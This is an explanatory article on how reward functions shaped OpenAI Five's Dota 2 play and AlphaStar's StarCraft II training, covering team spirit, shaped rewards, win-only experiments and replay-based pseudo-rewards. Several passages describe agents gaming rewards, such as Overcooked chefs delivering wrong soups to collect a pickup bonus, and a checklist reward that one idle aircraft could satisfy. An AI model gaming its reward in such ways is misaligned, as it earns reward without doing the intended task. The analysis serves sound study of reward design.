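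Berner and colleagues suggest that team spirit explains the difference. They had added the Rapier to the main run on 28 November 2018, after team spirit had reached 1. In Rerun, the heroes encountered the Rapier while their rewards were still partly selfish. A single death could pass this powerful weapon from one hero to another and change the reward each could expect. This extra variance may have kept the agent from learning a reliable *value function*, its estimate of future reward.

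The arithmetic makes the idea plausible. Suppose a Rapier is worth an extra 10 in Solo reward to whoever holds it, and it passes from one hero to a teammate. At τ = 0.3, the first hero's expected reward falls by 7 and the teammate's rises by 7. At τ = 1, neither changes. If an enemy picks it up instead, the first hero's expected reward falls by 9.6 at τ = 0.3, of which 7.6 is its share of the lost earnings and 2 is the rise in the enemy team's average. At τ = 1, it falls by 4, with 2 from each source.

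The team did not test this explanation, which would have required varying team spirit (τ) while keeping the Rapier. They compared training with and without the Rapier, and the two runs differed in other ways that could matter as much. By late November the original agent had been training for five months and played well enough to have beaten professional teams, so it may have been better at keeping a Rapier.

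### How much of the teamwork came from team spirit?

The professional commentator Blitz, who played against the June 2018 version, said it felt like facing "five selfless players". Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said in MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed expert humans* that collaboration can emerge "very naturally out of the incentives". In a June 2018 blog post, Irpan called team spirit the only direct encouragement for teamwork and found it "pretty interesting" that one number was enough.

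A copy of the same network controlled each of the five heroes, and the copies received almost identical information about the whole team. The final network also combined part of this information across the five copies before each chose its action. The heroes therefore had less need than human teammates to tell one another what they saw or guess what the others would do. Berner and colleagues did not measure how much of the coordination came from the shared network and information, and how much came from the shared reward.

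Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021) later tested team spirit in *Megaverse*. They trained teams of two and four agents on eight tasks in simulated 3D worlds, raising team spirit from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. It made no difference or hurt performance in seven of the tasks. In two of these, searching a maze and collecting objects, an agent could score well while ignoring its teammates, so sharing the reward only made the learning signal noisier.

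The exception was a task where agents stacked boxes into a tower. The agent that placed a box got a reward, which doubled with every level of height. Without team spirit, two agents did about as well as one, and four did worse than one, because they competed to place boxes instead of cooperating. Team spirit improved the results for both team sizes.

More recently, in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) isolated the question of who receives the reward. They used the cooking game Overcooked, in a kitchen where a counter separates two chefs. One chef has the ingredients and must pass them to the other, who can reach the pot. Delivering a correct soup earned 20, which the chefs split equally. They also earned bonuses for steps along the way, such as 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot. In one version each bonus went to the chef who took the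 step, as at τ = 0, and in the other the chefs split every bonus equally, as at τ = 1.

With divided bonuses, the chefs earned an average of 65.6 per game from deliveries. When the bonuses went only to the acting chef, they earned 0.4. The supplier then received nothing when its partner put an ingredient in the pot, so it had little reason to pass any. In 150 test games, the chefs with undivided bonuses delivered 407 soups, all of them wrong, and most contained one onion instead of three. The game paid a bonus of 5 for picking up a cooked soup whether or not it matched the order, and the agents had learned to collect that bonus.

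Urgun and Gungor then changed one term of a better reward function, which a language model had helped to write. Originally, a cook who put an ingredient in the pot received 4.5 and the supplier received 1.5. A team spirit of 0.5 would produce the same split between two players. When Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 to the cook, the average return fell by 67.7, again to 0.4, although the team's total reward for each event was the same. The number of useful ingredients placed in the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game.

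On this evidence, sharing matters most when success depends on work that the reward function does not count directly. The kitchen is an extreme case, because neither chef can make a soup alone. In Dota 2, a hero can learn to land last hits without help, but it may have to give up gold or its life for the team to win. The gradual schedule suits a game that requires both individual skill and teamwork, but neither outside study compared it with a fixed level of sharing. Urgun and Gungor also trained only two agents at a time, with five runs per condition.

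### Other ways to divide a team's reward

Team spirit below 1 reduces noise by changing what each hero is trying to achieve. *Difference rewards*, an older method associated with David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, aim to reduce the noise without that side effect. If G is the team's result and G₋ᵢ is what the result would have been without agent i, that agent receives

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

If a team would have scored 7 without a certain hero (G₋ᵢ) and scores 10 with it, the hero receives a reward of 3. A teammate's shot that would have happened anyway adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. Since the hero's actions cannot affect G₋ᵢ, any action that raises its reward also raises the team's result. A selfish reward doesn't guarantee this, because a hero can increase its own reward by taking a last hit from a teammate without improving the team's result.

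G₋ᵢ is hard to calculate. In Dota 2, a designer would have to replay each fight without the hero or train a model to estimate the result without that hero. Team spirit needs only the average of the five heroes' rewards and a reward table in which the designers have already marked which events belong to one hero and which to the team.

Some methods keep the reward shared and have the learning algorithm estimate each agent's contribution. One approach subtracts a *counterfactual baseline*, an estimate of how the team would have done if the agent had acted differently or been absent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that subtracting a baseline leaves the average training update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action, and gives a condition under which it makes the updates less noisy. Another approach, *value factorisation*,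 trains a value function for the whole team that combines separate parts for each agent.

The benefit of such methods seems to depend on the size of the team. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared shared and difference rewards in teams of language models. Difference rewards brought no benefit with three agents, raising accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for a shared reward. With nine agents, a version of difference rewards learned faster in 24 of 30 comparisons. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) also reports that drones learned better from individual rewards than from a shared one, and explains that each drone's contribution becomes harder to identify as the team grows.

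Even a fully shared reward can encourage individual effort if it is an average of individual scores, as OpenAI Five's Solo rewards are at τ = 1. *s³* (2026) trains groups of language models to solve problems together. It rewards the group if at least one member reaches the right answer, rather than averaging the members' scores, because an average would encourage each member to solve the problem separately.

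Simple sharing has nevertheless done well in practice. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent in a team of language models on one collective reward, without assigning individual credit. It cites earlier work on StarCraft benchmarks in which PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI Five also used, matched more elaborate credit-assignment methods using only the team's reward and a single network shared by all the agents.

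## What did OpenAI Five gain from its extra rewards, and what went wrong?

The extra rewards made the Dota 2 agent learn much faster. Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller version that was rewarded only for winning. It still learned to beat a scripted bot, but it needed far more experience. They did not test whether such an agent could have reached the professional level. The extra rewards did not prevent bad habits, and at one stage all five heroes crowded into a single lane. Later, a team member accidentally found a change that made the agent win more games without earning more reward.

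### Training on wins alone

In the win-only experiment, Berner and colleagues removed every reward except the one for the game's result. They also extended the horizon to an hour, so that the result would still count in the opening minutes. The comparison agent kept the extra rewards and the 180-second horizon, and the other settings were identical.

The agent rewarded only for winning reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. It should almost never lose to the team's scripted bot, which is rated about 100 to 105 and can beat beginners but not amateurs. The agent was rated about 100 points below the version that beat Team OG, but that version had trained for months with much larger batches. In other small-scale experiments, agents with the extra rewards passed 175.

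Berner and colleagues were surprised that the win-only agent did so well. They say it needed much more experience but don't give a figure. In an earlier OpenAI test on one-against-one games, a bot rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than with extra rewards, and its progress partly stalled midway. It reached a rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one bot. These ratings are on a different scale from those for five-against-five games. The two bots may not have trained for equally long, so the 20-point gap is less informative than the difference in speed.

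A tenfold slowdown would have turned OpenAI Five's 180 days of training into about five years. Even if an agent rewarded only for winning could eventually have matched it, the project might not have been practical without the extra rewards.

After watching the win-only agent's games, the team thought it played the opening poorly but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. This impression fits how the agent learned. The training algorithm evaluated an action mainly by what happened over the next few seconds, including any change in the agent's estimate of its future reward. Late in the game, a successful fight may lead to a win within a minute, so the agent can soon learn that such fights are valuable. In the opening, it would first have to learn that a small lead in gold makes a distant win slightly more likely. The extra rewards remove that step by rewarding gold directly.

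The experiment can't show how much of the slowdown came from removing the extra rewards, because the two agents also had different horizons. A longer horizon makes learning noisier, so the comparison agent's one-hour horizon might also have slowed it. Separating the two effects would have required a third agent with both the extra rewards and the one-hour horizon. Berner and colleagues tried longer horizons on an already skilled agent, and its win rate rose with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes, but an agent just starting to learn might not benefit in the same way.

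The agents also differed in team spirit, which sets how much reward the heroes share. A win rewards all five heroes equally, so the win-only agent in effect trained with a team spirit of 1, while the comparison agent had a team spirit of 0.3. Sharing rewards adds noise, which could explain some of the slowdown.

### A comparison with equal horizons

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) avoided the problem of unequal horizons. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players spread across a grid, build armies and try to capture each other's base. The team trained four agents on wins and losses alone and four with an added potential-based reward, and did not discount future rewards for either group.

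The potential depended on how a player's army and land compared with the opponent's. An army lead of 60% or more added 0.3, a land lead of 30% or more added another 0.3, and equivalent deficits subtracted the same amounts. By comparison, a win was worth 1. An agent that lost its lead also lost the reward it had received for it.

After 24 hours of training, the agents with the added reward had Elo skill ratings about 150 points higher than the others and won 75% of their games against them. After 48 hours, the average lead had shrunk to about 90 points. The agents were level in two of the four matched pairs, and the agent with the added reward led by 152 and 219 points in the other two.

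Straka and colleagues then trained their final agent on wins and losses alone, using about ten times as much experience as in the comparison. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month run on the game's public ladder. It also won 189 of 256 games against the player the game's community regards as the best of all time. The added reward had given the smaller agents a head start, but the final agent reached superhuman play without it. The team expects this advantage to keep shrinking with more training, but they did not test this by training an agent with the added reward at full scale.

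Generals.io is a much easier test of win-only training than Dota 2. Its self-play games averaged about 730 turns, compared with 20,000 decisions in a Dota 2 game. Starting with the two bases only 2 to 6 cells apart also helped the agents, because an untrained agent moving at random would rarely capture a distant base. The distance grew as the agents improved.

Learning from wins and losses alone can fail even in short games. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark that uses fighting games, reports that standard algorithms could not learn to play well this way. Its developers added rewards for damaging the opponent and penalties for taking damage.

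In Dota 2, longer training made at least one special reward unnecessary. Players can walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the creeps meet the enemy in a safer place. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach its one-against-one bot this trick, called creep blocking. Then a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and the agent learned creep blocking without that reward.

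### Five heroes in one lane

At one stage of development, OpenAI Five's heroes began moving along a single lane as a group of five, fighting any opponent they met. According to Berner and colleagues, this brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources in the other two lanes.

The published weights suggest why the heroes might group together. Destroying an outer tower earns each of the five heroes 2.25, or 11.25 for the team. A last hit earns one hero about 0.4, so the tower is worth about 28 last hits. Five heroes together can destroy a tower and win fights quickly, while the losses from neglecting the other lanes build up one creep at a time.

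Berner and colleagues call the habit a *local minimum*, a strategy that small changes make worse even though a very different strategy would be better. If one hero left the group, its four teammates might have to fight five opponents. The team would probably do worse, and the hero would learn to stay. Several heroes would have to change their behavior at once to discover the benefits of spreading out.

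On this account, the reward function correctly gave spreading out a higher reward than grouping, but the agent failed to find the better strategy. Potential-based shaping might not have helped, since it does not guarantee that training will find the best policy.

The horizon may also have contributed. In the training run that OpenAI described in June 2018, the discount factor started at 0.998, which corresponds to a horizon of about 67 seconds. At that horizon, a loss of resources five minutes later counts for about 1% of its full value, compared with about 20% at a 180-second horizon and 70% at the final 840-second horizon. With a short enough horizon, grouping could have been the best policy for the discounted reward.

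The team responded with the lane penalty to make the heroes spread out. Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the lane assignments, found little difference, and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary.

The penalty may still have helped when Berner and colleagues introduced it. The project had changed in many ways by the time of the comparison, and the longer horizon or the larger batches may have solved the problem on their own. The comparison also measured overall skill, and they do not report how often the heroes still grouped together.

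Grouping was sometimes a good strategy, but the early version of the agent did it too much and neglected everything else. OpenAI's June 2018 post lists attacks by all five heroes among the advanced strategies the agent learned, and the final agent still relied heavily on large group battles.

### More wins for the same reward

A team member investigating a failed attempt to transfer the trained network to a new version of the system found that replacing 128 of the network's parameters with zeros made the agent better. The altered version won about 55% of its games against the original.

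Those parameters were left over from the experiment with random team spirit. For each game, the code had picked one of four values of team spirit and given the agent a matching list of 128 learned numbers as an input. The team hoped that a mixture of selfish and selfless games would lead the agent to explore different styles. They soon decided it wasn't helping, but they had no easy way to remove an input from a trained network, so they gave the agent the same list in every game.

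From then on, the 128 numbers carried no information about the game and only added a constant to the next layer. Training could have produced the same effect by adjusting other parameters, so there was more than one way to make the improvement, and training had found none of them.

Berner and colleagues believe this happened because the altered agent won more often but earned about the same shaped reward. Training adjusts parameters to increase the reward, so it doesn't favor changes that lead to more wins without more reward.

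Two versions of the agent earned about the same shaped reward, but one was better at winning, which is direct evidence of a gap between the two goals. The reward table already shows that such a gap could exist. For example, a team can earn more by destroying a barracks before it finishes the game.

The improvement was small. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 1.2 TrueSkill points, less than the typical 2-point difference between identical small-scale training runs. Berner and colleagues do not say how many games they played. They would have needed at least several hundred to be confident of the difference, since a 55% record over 400 games is two standard errors above 50%.

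There are two possible explanations for why the reward stayed about the same. Each hero receives 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, so an agent that wins 55% of its games averages 0.5 per hero from results alone, ignoring discounting. The altered agent may have earned about 0.5 less from the extra rewards, which would cancel out the benefit of winning. Or its total reward may have risen by about 0.5, which was too small to notice among much larger swings, such as the 3 a hero loses by dying from full health at the start of a game.

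In the first case, the extra rewards encouraged behavior that made winning less likely. In the second, they did not conflict with winning, but they added so much noise that it could hide a real improvement during training. The published account does not give the reward totals needed to tell the two cases apart.

Berner and colleagues also don't know why zero worked. Nothing about the network's design made zero a special value for these 128 parameters, and a random change to a trained network usually makes it worse. Moving the parameters toward zero improved performance, but every random direction the team tried reduced it.

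OpenAI had found a simpler fault in 2018, a bug that gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. The agent had beaten amateur teams despite the bug. In a forum comment (*jsevillamol's shortform*), jsevillamol cites OpenAI Five as a possible counterexample to the idea that training amplifies small errors in a goal, but calls the case "hardly conclusive". The penalty may have affected few of the agent's decisions, because a hero reaches level 25 only late in a game, if at all. OpenAI also fixed several bugs at once, so its before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much difference this one made.

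### Did the rewards shape its playing style?

Early in training, OpenAI Five favored large group fights over building up resources. It often won in under 20 minutes when it gained an early lead, but it could not recover from falling behind and could take more than 45 minutes to lose. Later versions learned to avoid fights and gather resources when they were behind. Berner and colleagues base this description on comments from human players, and they caution that playing style is hard to analyze rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it.

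In an August 2018 post, OpenAI attributed the agent's "high-pressure playstyle" to the couriers that deliver items to heroes. Each hero had previously had its own invulnerable courier, which kept bringing healing items, so heroes could continue an attack when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI switched to a single, vulnerable courier that August, shortly before the agent played at The International, the game's annual world championship. The reward function could also have encouraged early attacks, because the rewards for towers are large and shrink as the game goes on.

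The couriers can't be the whole explanation, because the agent still played aggressively after the change. Its second win against Team OG, in April 2019, took less than 21 minutes.

OpenAI also saw the agent's preference for towers as a sign of long-term planning. The June 2018 version was good at choosing which objectives to attack, though the commentator Blitz estimated that it was only about average at last-hitting. OpenAI reasoned that the agent was giving up immediate gold for control of the map, which pays off later. But the published reward function rewards damage to a tower within seconds, so an agent could choose the tower over the gold without looking far ahead.

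The final agent used up items and powerful spells more readily than human players, who often save them for a better opportunity. In the first game against Team OG, it also surprised spectators by paying gold to bring dead heroes back immediately, a move called a buyback. Player.One reports that Greg Brockman found this unsurprising, since the agent generally favored short-term gains. The reward function may have contributed, because a hero that spends gold keeps the reward it got for collecting it. A buyback therefore doesn't reduce the agent's reward at the time, and the agent has to learn the disadvantages from what happens later. By then, though, the agent's horizon was 14 minutes, long enough to account for many of those later effects.

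OpenAI Five also spread its gold more evenly than the human champions, Team OG. At the end of the first game, according to The Game Haus (2019), OpenAI Five's richest and poorest heroes were just over 7,000 gold apart in net worth, while Team OG's were more than 18,000 apart. The reward function gives the same reward for a unit of gold whichever hero collects it, so it provides no direct incentive to favor the strongest heroes. But this was a single game, and The Game Haus suggests that OpenAI Five's success in team fights may have brought extra gold to its weaker heroes.

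It is also unclear whether the agent's priorities contributed to its two losses at The International in August 2018. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* argues that gold indicates a team's strength better than kills do, and that repeatedly killing weak heroes achieves less than killing important ones. OpenAI lowered some of the intermediate rewards after the first loss (The Register, 2018), but the agent lost the next match too. OpenAI (2019) later credited its victory over Team OG to eight times as much training computation, rather than to a change in the reward.

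To measure how the rewards affected playing style, the team would have needed to train agents with different rewards to a similar level of skill and compare how they played. The closest available comparison is the win-only agent, which was much weaker than the final one. It learned to coordinate fights late in the game without any reward for kills, towers or gold, so an agent could learn to fight as a group without the extra rewards, though they may have made OpenAI Five fight earlier or more often.

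## How did AlphaStar turn human games into rewards?

DeepMind's team rewarded AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, for the result of each game and, for part of its training, for building what a human player had built in a recorded game. Vinyals and colleagues call these extra rewards *pseudo-rewards*. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar had no list of rewards for in-game events, so it earned nothing for collecting minerals, killing units or destroying buildings. The team also used human games in two other ways. One, a penalty for straying from human habits, added more to the agent's strength in their experiments than the pseudo-rewards did.

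The team did not discount the reward for a game's result, so that it would "accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". A win after 40 minutes is therefore worth as much as a win after eight. Since a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an agent's expected reward is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. For example, an agent that wins 60% of its games and loses the rest has an expected reward of 0.2.

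### Why trial and error misses the air force

Vinyals and colleagues use an example to explain the need for human data. Suppose an agent has learned to build ground troops and control them well in battle. If it tries aircraft, it flies them badly because it has never practised, and it loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground troops. To find out that aircraft are better, it would have to happen to construct the right buildings in the right order and then fly well, over thousands of steps.

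DeepMind's David Choi, who helped design AlphaStar, gives a fuller example in his 2020 master's thesis. The Banshee is a Terran aircraft that can harass an opponent whose air defences are weak. To use it, a player has to scout those defences, construct a series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research a cloak that makes it invisible, and then attack, retreat and switch the cloak on and off at the right moments. A player who leaves out any of these steps does worse than one who never tries the strategy, so an agent must discover the whole plan at once.

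If a plan needs ten choices and an exploring agent makes each one with a probability of one in ten, it will carry out the whole plan roughly once in ten billion games. AlphaStar's training code processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent. Over 44 days that comes to about 190 billion steps, or fewer than 200 million games at a thousand or more steps each, so the agent would probably never carry out the whole plan during training.

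OpenAI used its lane penalty when OpenAI Five got stuck in a similar way. A penalty for building ground troops might have pushed AlphaStar to change strategy, but it would not have taught the agent how to use aircraft. Human players already knew how, and Blizzard had released records of their games.

### What the statistic z records

DeepMind's team collected 971,000 of these records, or *replays*, from players in the top 22%. From each replay they extracted a summary of the player's strategy, which they call the *statistic z*. It has two parts:

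- the build order, meaning the first 20 units and buildings that the player made, in sequence
- the cumulative statistics, meaning the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that were present during the game

The policy takes z as an input alongside its observations of the game, so it can act differently in the same situation depending on whether z comes from a game with early aircraft or one with a large ground army.

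z leaves out much of what the player did, including where they put buildings, when their army attacked and how they controlled it in battle. An agent can therefore match z exactly and still lose. It has to learn everything else from the reward for the game's result.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they needed knowledge of StarCraft to choose what z should contain, and most of the hand-engineering is in that choice. OpenAI's designers had to decide how much a unit of gold was worth compared with a tower. DeepMind's designers instead decided that openings and unit types summarized a strategy well, and took the strategies themselves from replays. They still had to set weights to balance the different rewards in training.

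A recorded strategy may also be a poor fit for the game in which AlphaStar uses it. The human player chose it partly in response to one opponent, and AlphaStar follows it against another. The replays also came from StarCraft II versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, while AlphaStar played its ranked games on version 4.9.3, so balance changes could have weakened some of the recorded strategies.

### Comparing two build orders

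To reward an agent for following a build order, the training code must measure how far apart two build orders are. It uses the *edit distance*, the smallest number of changes that turns one list into the other. Each change adds, removes or replaces one item.

Suppose a Protoss player's first five buildings were a Pylon for power, a Gateway for ground troops, an Assimilator for gas, a Cybernetics Core for technology and a Stargate for aircraft. The agent follows the same plan but builds a second Gateway before the Stargate, so its first five buildings don't include a Stargate.

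| Position | Human player | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pylon | Pylon |
| 2 | Gateway | Gateway |
| 3 | Assimilator | Gateway |
| 4 | Cybernetics Core | Assimilator |
| 5 | Stargate | Cybernetics Core |

Three of the five entries differ when we compare the lists position by position. The edit distance is only 2, because removing the second Gateway and adding a Stargate at the end turns the agent's list into the human's. Edit distance is the fairer measure here, since the agent departed from the plan only once. In a full list of 20, one extra building at the start could shift every later item and cause as many as 20 mismatches, but the edit distance would still be 2.

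The edit distance doesn't reflect which items matter most. If the agent copies the first four buildings and then builds a Robotics Facility, which mainly produces ground machines, its edit distance is only 1, even though it has given up on aircraft.

*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) describes how the comparison runs during a game, based on Liu's own small-scale reproduction of the agent. Before each game, the code picks a human replay with the same race and map. The replay advances alongside the game, and at every step the code turns the difference between the agent and the human player into a negative reward. By this account, the agent also loses reward for being late. If the human has finished four buildings and the agent has finished only the first three, the difference is 1 until the agent catches up.

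### A checklist for everything else

Order does not matter for the cumulative statistics, so the code can treat them as a checklist. It compares two checklists by their *Hamming distance*, the number of entries on which they disagree. The agent that built a Robotics Facility in place of a Stargate does much worse on this measure:

| Present during the game? | Human player | Agent | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
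| Gateway | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Stargate | Yes | No | 1 |
| Robotics Facility | No | Yes | 1 |
| Stalker (ground unit) | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Phoenix (aircraft) | Yes | No | 1 |
| Immortal (ground machine) | No | Yes | 1 |

The Hamming distance is 4, while the edit distance for the first five buildings is 1. One change of plan affects several entries because each production building leads to its own units.

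If a checklist of this kind records only whether a unit was present, one Phoenix satisfies it as well as 20 would. An agent could build one, leave it at its base and collect the reward without learning anything about flying. The resources needed to build it discourage this a little, as does the penalty for straying from human habits, since human players rarely build an aircraft and then ignore it.

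Unlike potential-based shaping rewards, these pseudo-rewards do not cancel out over a game. An agent that ends the game far from its assigned strategy receives less reward than one that ends close to it, even if both win. The designers wanted the pseudo-rewards to change what the agent did in a given game, and they protected the goal of winning in other ways, such as leaving the pseudo-rewards off most of the time.

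### One value function for each reward

Each type of pseudo-reward is active with a probability of 25%. Suppose there are two types, one for the build order and one for the checklist, and the code switches them on independently at the start of each game. Neither would be active in 56% of games, so the agent would get no pseudo-reward for imitating a particular human player. Only one would be active in 38% of games, and both in 6%.

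AlphaStar has a separate value function for each type of reward. Training strengthens actions that turn out better than the value function predicted, so a poor prediction can make a good action look bad. If an agent's expected reward is 0.2 from the result of the game and −0.3 for departing from its build order, a single value function would have to predict −0.1 when the build-order reward is on and 0.2 when it is off. With separate functions, the prediction for the result is 0.2 in both cases. The rewards also arrive at different times, since the agent completes its first 20 units and buildings early in the game but learns the result only at the end.

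Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, give a formula for these estimates. Their agent is a smaller version of AlphaStar that they built from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode. If b is the network's raw output, the estimate is

V = (2/π) × arctan(πb/2)

This keeps V between −1 and 1, the same range as the reward for the game's result. A raw output of 1 becomes 0.64, and a raw output of 5 becomes 0.92.

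The training code computes a separate update for each reward and adds the updates together, each with its own weight. The sum also includes the penalty for straying from human play and a term that encourages the agent to vary its actions.

### Three uses of the same replays

The pseudo-rewards were only one of three ways in which DeepMind's team used human games during training.

| Use | What it does | When it applies |
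|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Gives the agent a policy that already imitates human players | Before reinforcement learning |
| Penalty for straying | Penalizes the agent when its action probabilities differ from the imitation policy's | Throughout reinforcement learning |
| Pseudo-rewards | Reward the agent for matching one human game's strategy, as summarized by z | In some reinforcement-learning games |

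The team first trained the network to predict what human players did at each moment of their games. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%. Before any training with rewards, this agent ranked above 84% of human players.

The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p is the probability that the agent gives to an action and q is the probability that the imitation policy gives to it, the divergence is the sum, over all actions, of

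p × ln(p/q)

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose that, at some point in the game, the imitation policy chooses ground troops 90% of the time and aircraft 10% of the time. If the agent almost gives up on aircraft and chooses them only 0.1% of the time, the divergence is 0.10. If it chooses aircraft 99% of the time, the divergence is 2.2. (Swapping p and q gives 0.37 and 3.8.)

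The penalty is therefore large when the agent does something human players rarely do, but small when it drops one of their less common strategies. This keeps the agent close to ordinary human play, but it could still stop practising with aircraft with only a small penalty. The pseudo-rewards counter this by rewarding the agent for building aircraft whenever z comes from a game with early aircraft, however rare that strategy is among human players.

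The penalty applies to the probabilities behind each decision, including small decisions such as which unit to move and where, whereas the pseudo-rewards depend only on what the agent has built. The agent can therefore earn the pseudo-rewards while fighting in a way no human would.

### Following a strategy or choosing one

During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar trained in two modes. In the conditioned mode, it received a z from a human game and could earn pseudo-rewards for following it. In the unconditioned mode, it received no z and chose its own strategy. The imitation stage had prepared the network for both modes, because the team had blanked out z in 10% of its training examples.

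AlphaStar played all its ranked games on Battle.net, the game's official online service, in the unconditioned mode, so the agent that reached Grandmaster was not following a build order that someone had picked for it.

Practice in the conditioned mode could still have shaped those games, because both modes use the same network. An agent that has to build aircraft in some training games gets better at flying them. Once it can win with aircraft, the reward for the result encourages it to choose them when it is free to decide. If a human strategy is poor, the agent can follow it when given the matching z and avoid it otherwise.

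OpenAI Five had no such separation. Its main training run rewarded gold in every game, and nothing in the agent's input showed whether a game rewarded gold or only winning. So the agent carried any bad habits it learned from the extra rewards into its matches.

AlphaStar trained against other agents in a *league*, a population that grew to almost 900 saved players. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat the whole league. Nine others, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Vinyals and colleagues describe the pseudo-rewards as part of the main agents' training.

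The team also used z to make opponents for testing. They picked interesting human strategies by hand, such as early flying units or a "cannon rush", in which a player secretly builds gun towers beside the enemy's base. They trained agents with z fixed to these strategies, 17 in all, and kept them out of the league. The main agents did better against these opponents as training went on.

### The objectives of January 2019

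The version of AlphaStar that beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in December 2018 used a different method to keep its strategies varied. According to DeepMind's January 2019 post, each agent in the league had its own learning objective. For example, one agent might have to beat a single competitor, while another might have to beat a range of competitors and build more of a particular unit. The team adapted these objectives during training.

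A bonus for building a certain unit is an ordinary shaped reward, much closer to OpenAI Five's than to the later pseudo-rewards. It can make an agent try a neglected unit, but it doesn't specify which buildings should come first or which other units belong in the same army. A z from a human game covers all of these together, in a combination at least one competent player thought worth trying. The published league no longer used unit bonuses. Its three types of agent differed only in their opponents, when the team saved copies of them, and how often it reset them to the imitation policy.

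The January league produced many different strategies. Its agents first favored risky surprise attacks, including cannon rushes, and later moved to sounder strategies, such as building more workers than a base normally supports or sacrificing two Oracles, a type of aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's economy. After his five losses, TLO said the agent had shown him strategies he "hadn't thought of before".

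A commenter on the LessWrong post *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* found AlphaStar's victory much less satisfying than those of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier board-game program, partly because AlphaStar seemed unable to explore the strategies of even a single game.

DeepMind published no experiment comparing the January objectives with the later use of z. The two versions of AlphaStar also differed in training time, in the number of races and maps, and in limits on the agent's view and speed, so their results cannot show which method worked better.

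### What each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues measured what human data contributed to the published version of AlphaStar. They trained agents with no human data and then with increasing amounts of it, and gave each an Elo rating on a scale where a bot that never acts is rated 0.

| Training | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | – |
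| Imitation alone | 936 | 787 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 | 84 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 | 140 |

Without human data, the agent was hardly better than one that did nothing. The game's built-in "very easy" bot has a rating of 418 on this scale, and the "elite" bot has a rating of 603.

The small gain in the third row is more surprising. An agent that started from human play and then trained by reinforcement learning without the penalty gained only 84 points over its starting policy, while the same kind of training with the penalty added 464. Without the penalty to keep it near human play, the agent may have improved against its training opponents while forgetting how to deal with strategies it no longer met, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

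Adding z raised the rating by another 140 points. A player with a 140-point lead would win about 59% of games under the paper's rating formula, or 69% under the one used in chess. Other choices had effects of similar size. Adding exploiters that targeted the main agents raised the rating by 153 points, and removing the limit on how fast the agent could act lowered it by 148. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have refined its control of units instead of learning varied strategies.

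The 140-point gain combines the effects of the pseudo-rewards and of giving the policy z as an input, because the last row adds both and the team reports no agent that had only one. The team also added z last, when the agent already had the penalty. Without the penalty, the pseudo-rewards might have added much more than 140 points, since the two methods partly serve the same purpose, or they might have added less.

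The choice of test opponents may also have favored z. The opponents included the 17 agents trained to follow fixed human strategies and 40 early agents from the full league. An agent that has practised many human strategies should be well prepared for opponents like these. The test is sensible if the aim is to beat human players, but it is a weaker measure of strength against opponents who play unlike humans.

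All the agents in this experiment trained in a simplified setting, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters. Training stopped at ten billion steps, which takes a little over two days at the usual speed, while the final agents trained for 44 days. The team estimated each rating from 11,000 games, so the ratings are precise, but two training runs with identical settings can still produce agents of different strength.

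The short training time matters most for the agent without human data. Its rating of 149 shows how far it got in about two days, and it may have been able to improve further, since an early version of AlphaStar that learned entirely by self-play beat the game's built-in bots using basic strategies. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) correctly states that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster only with human demonstrations, but this experiment doesn't support its claim that reinforcement learning by itself learned to play at a high level.

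### Did copying humans hold AlphaStar back?

Vinyals and colleagues wanted AlphaStar to resemble human players because human data helped the agent find good strategies and prepared it to play against humans. Agents that learn only from one another can become expert at countering strategies that no human uses.

Vinyals and colleagues also credit human data with making the agent's play look fairer. AlphaStar could select groups of its own units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than human players can, but they say it made little use of this advantage because of habits it had learned from humans. Liu is less convinced. He calculates that, excluding camera movements, the Protoss agent performed 58% more effective actions a minute than its human opponents, and he argues that many of its wins came from precise control instead of strategy.

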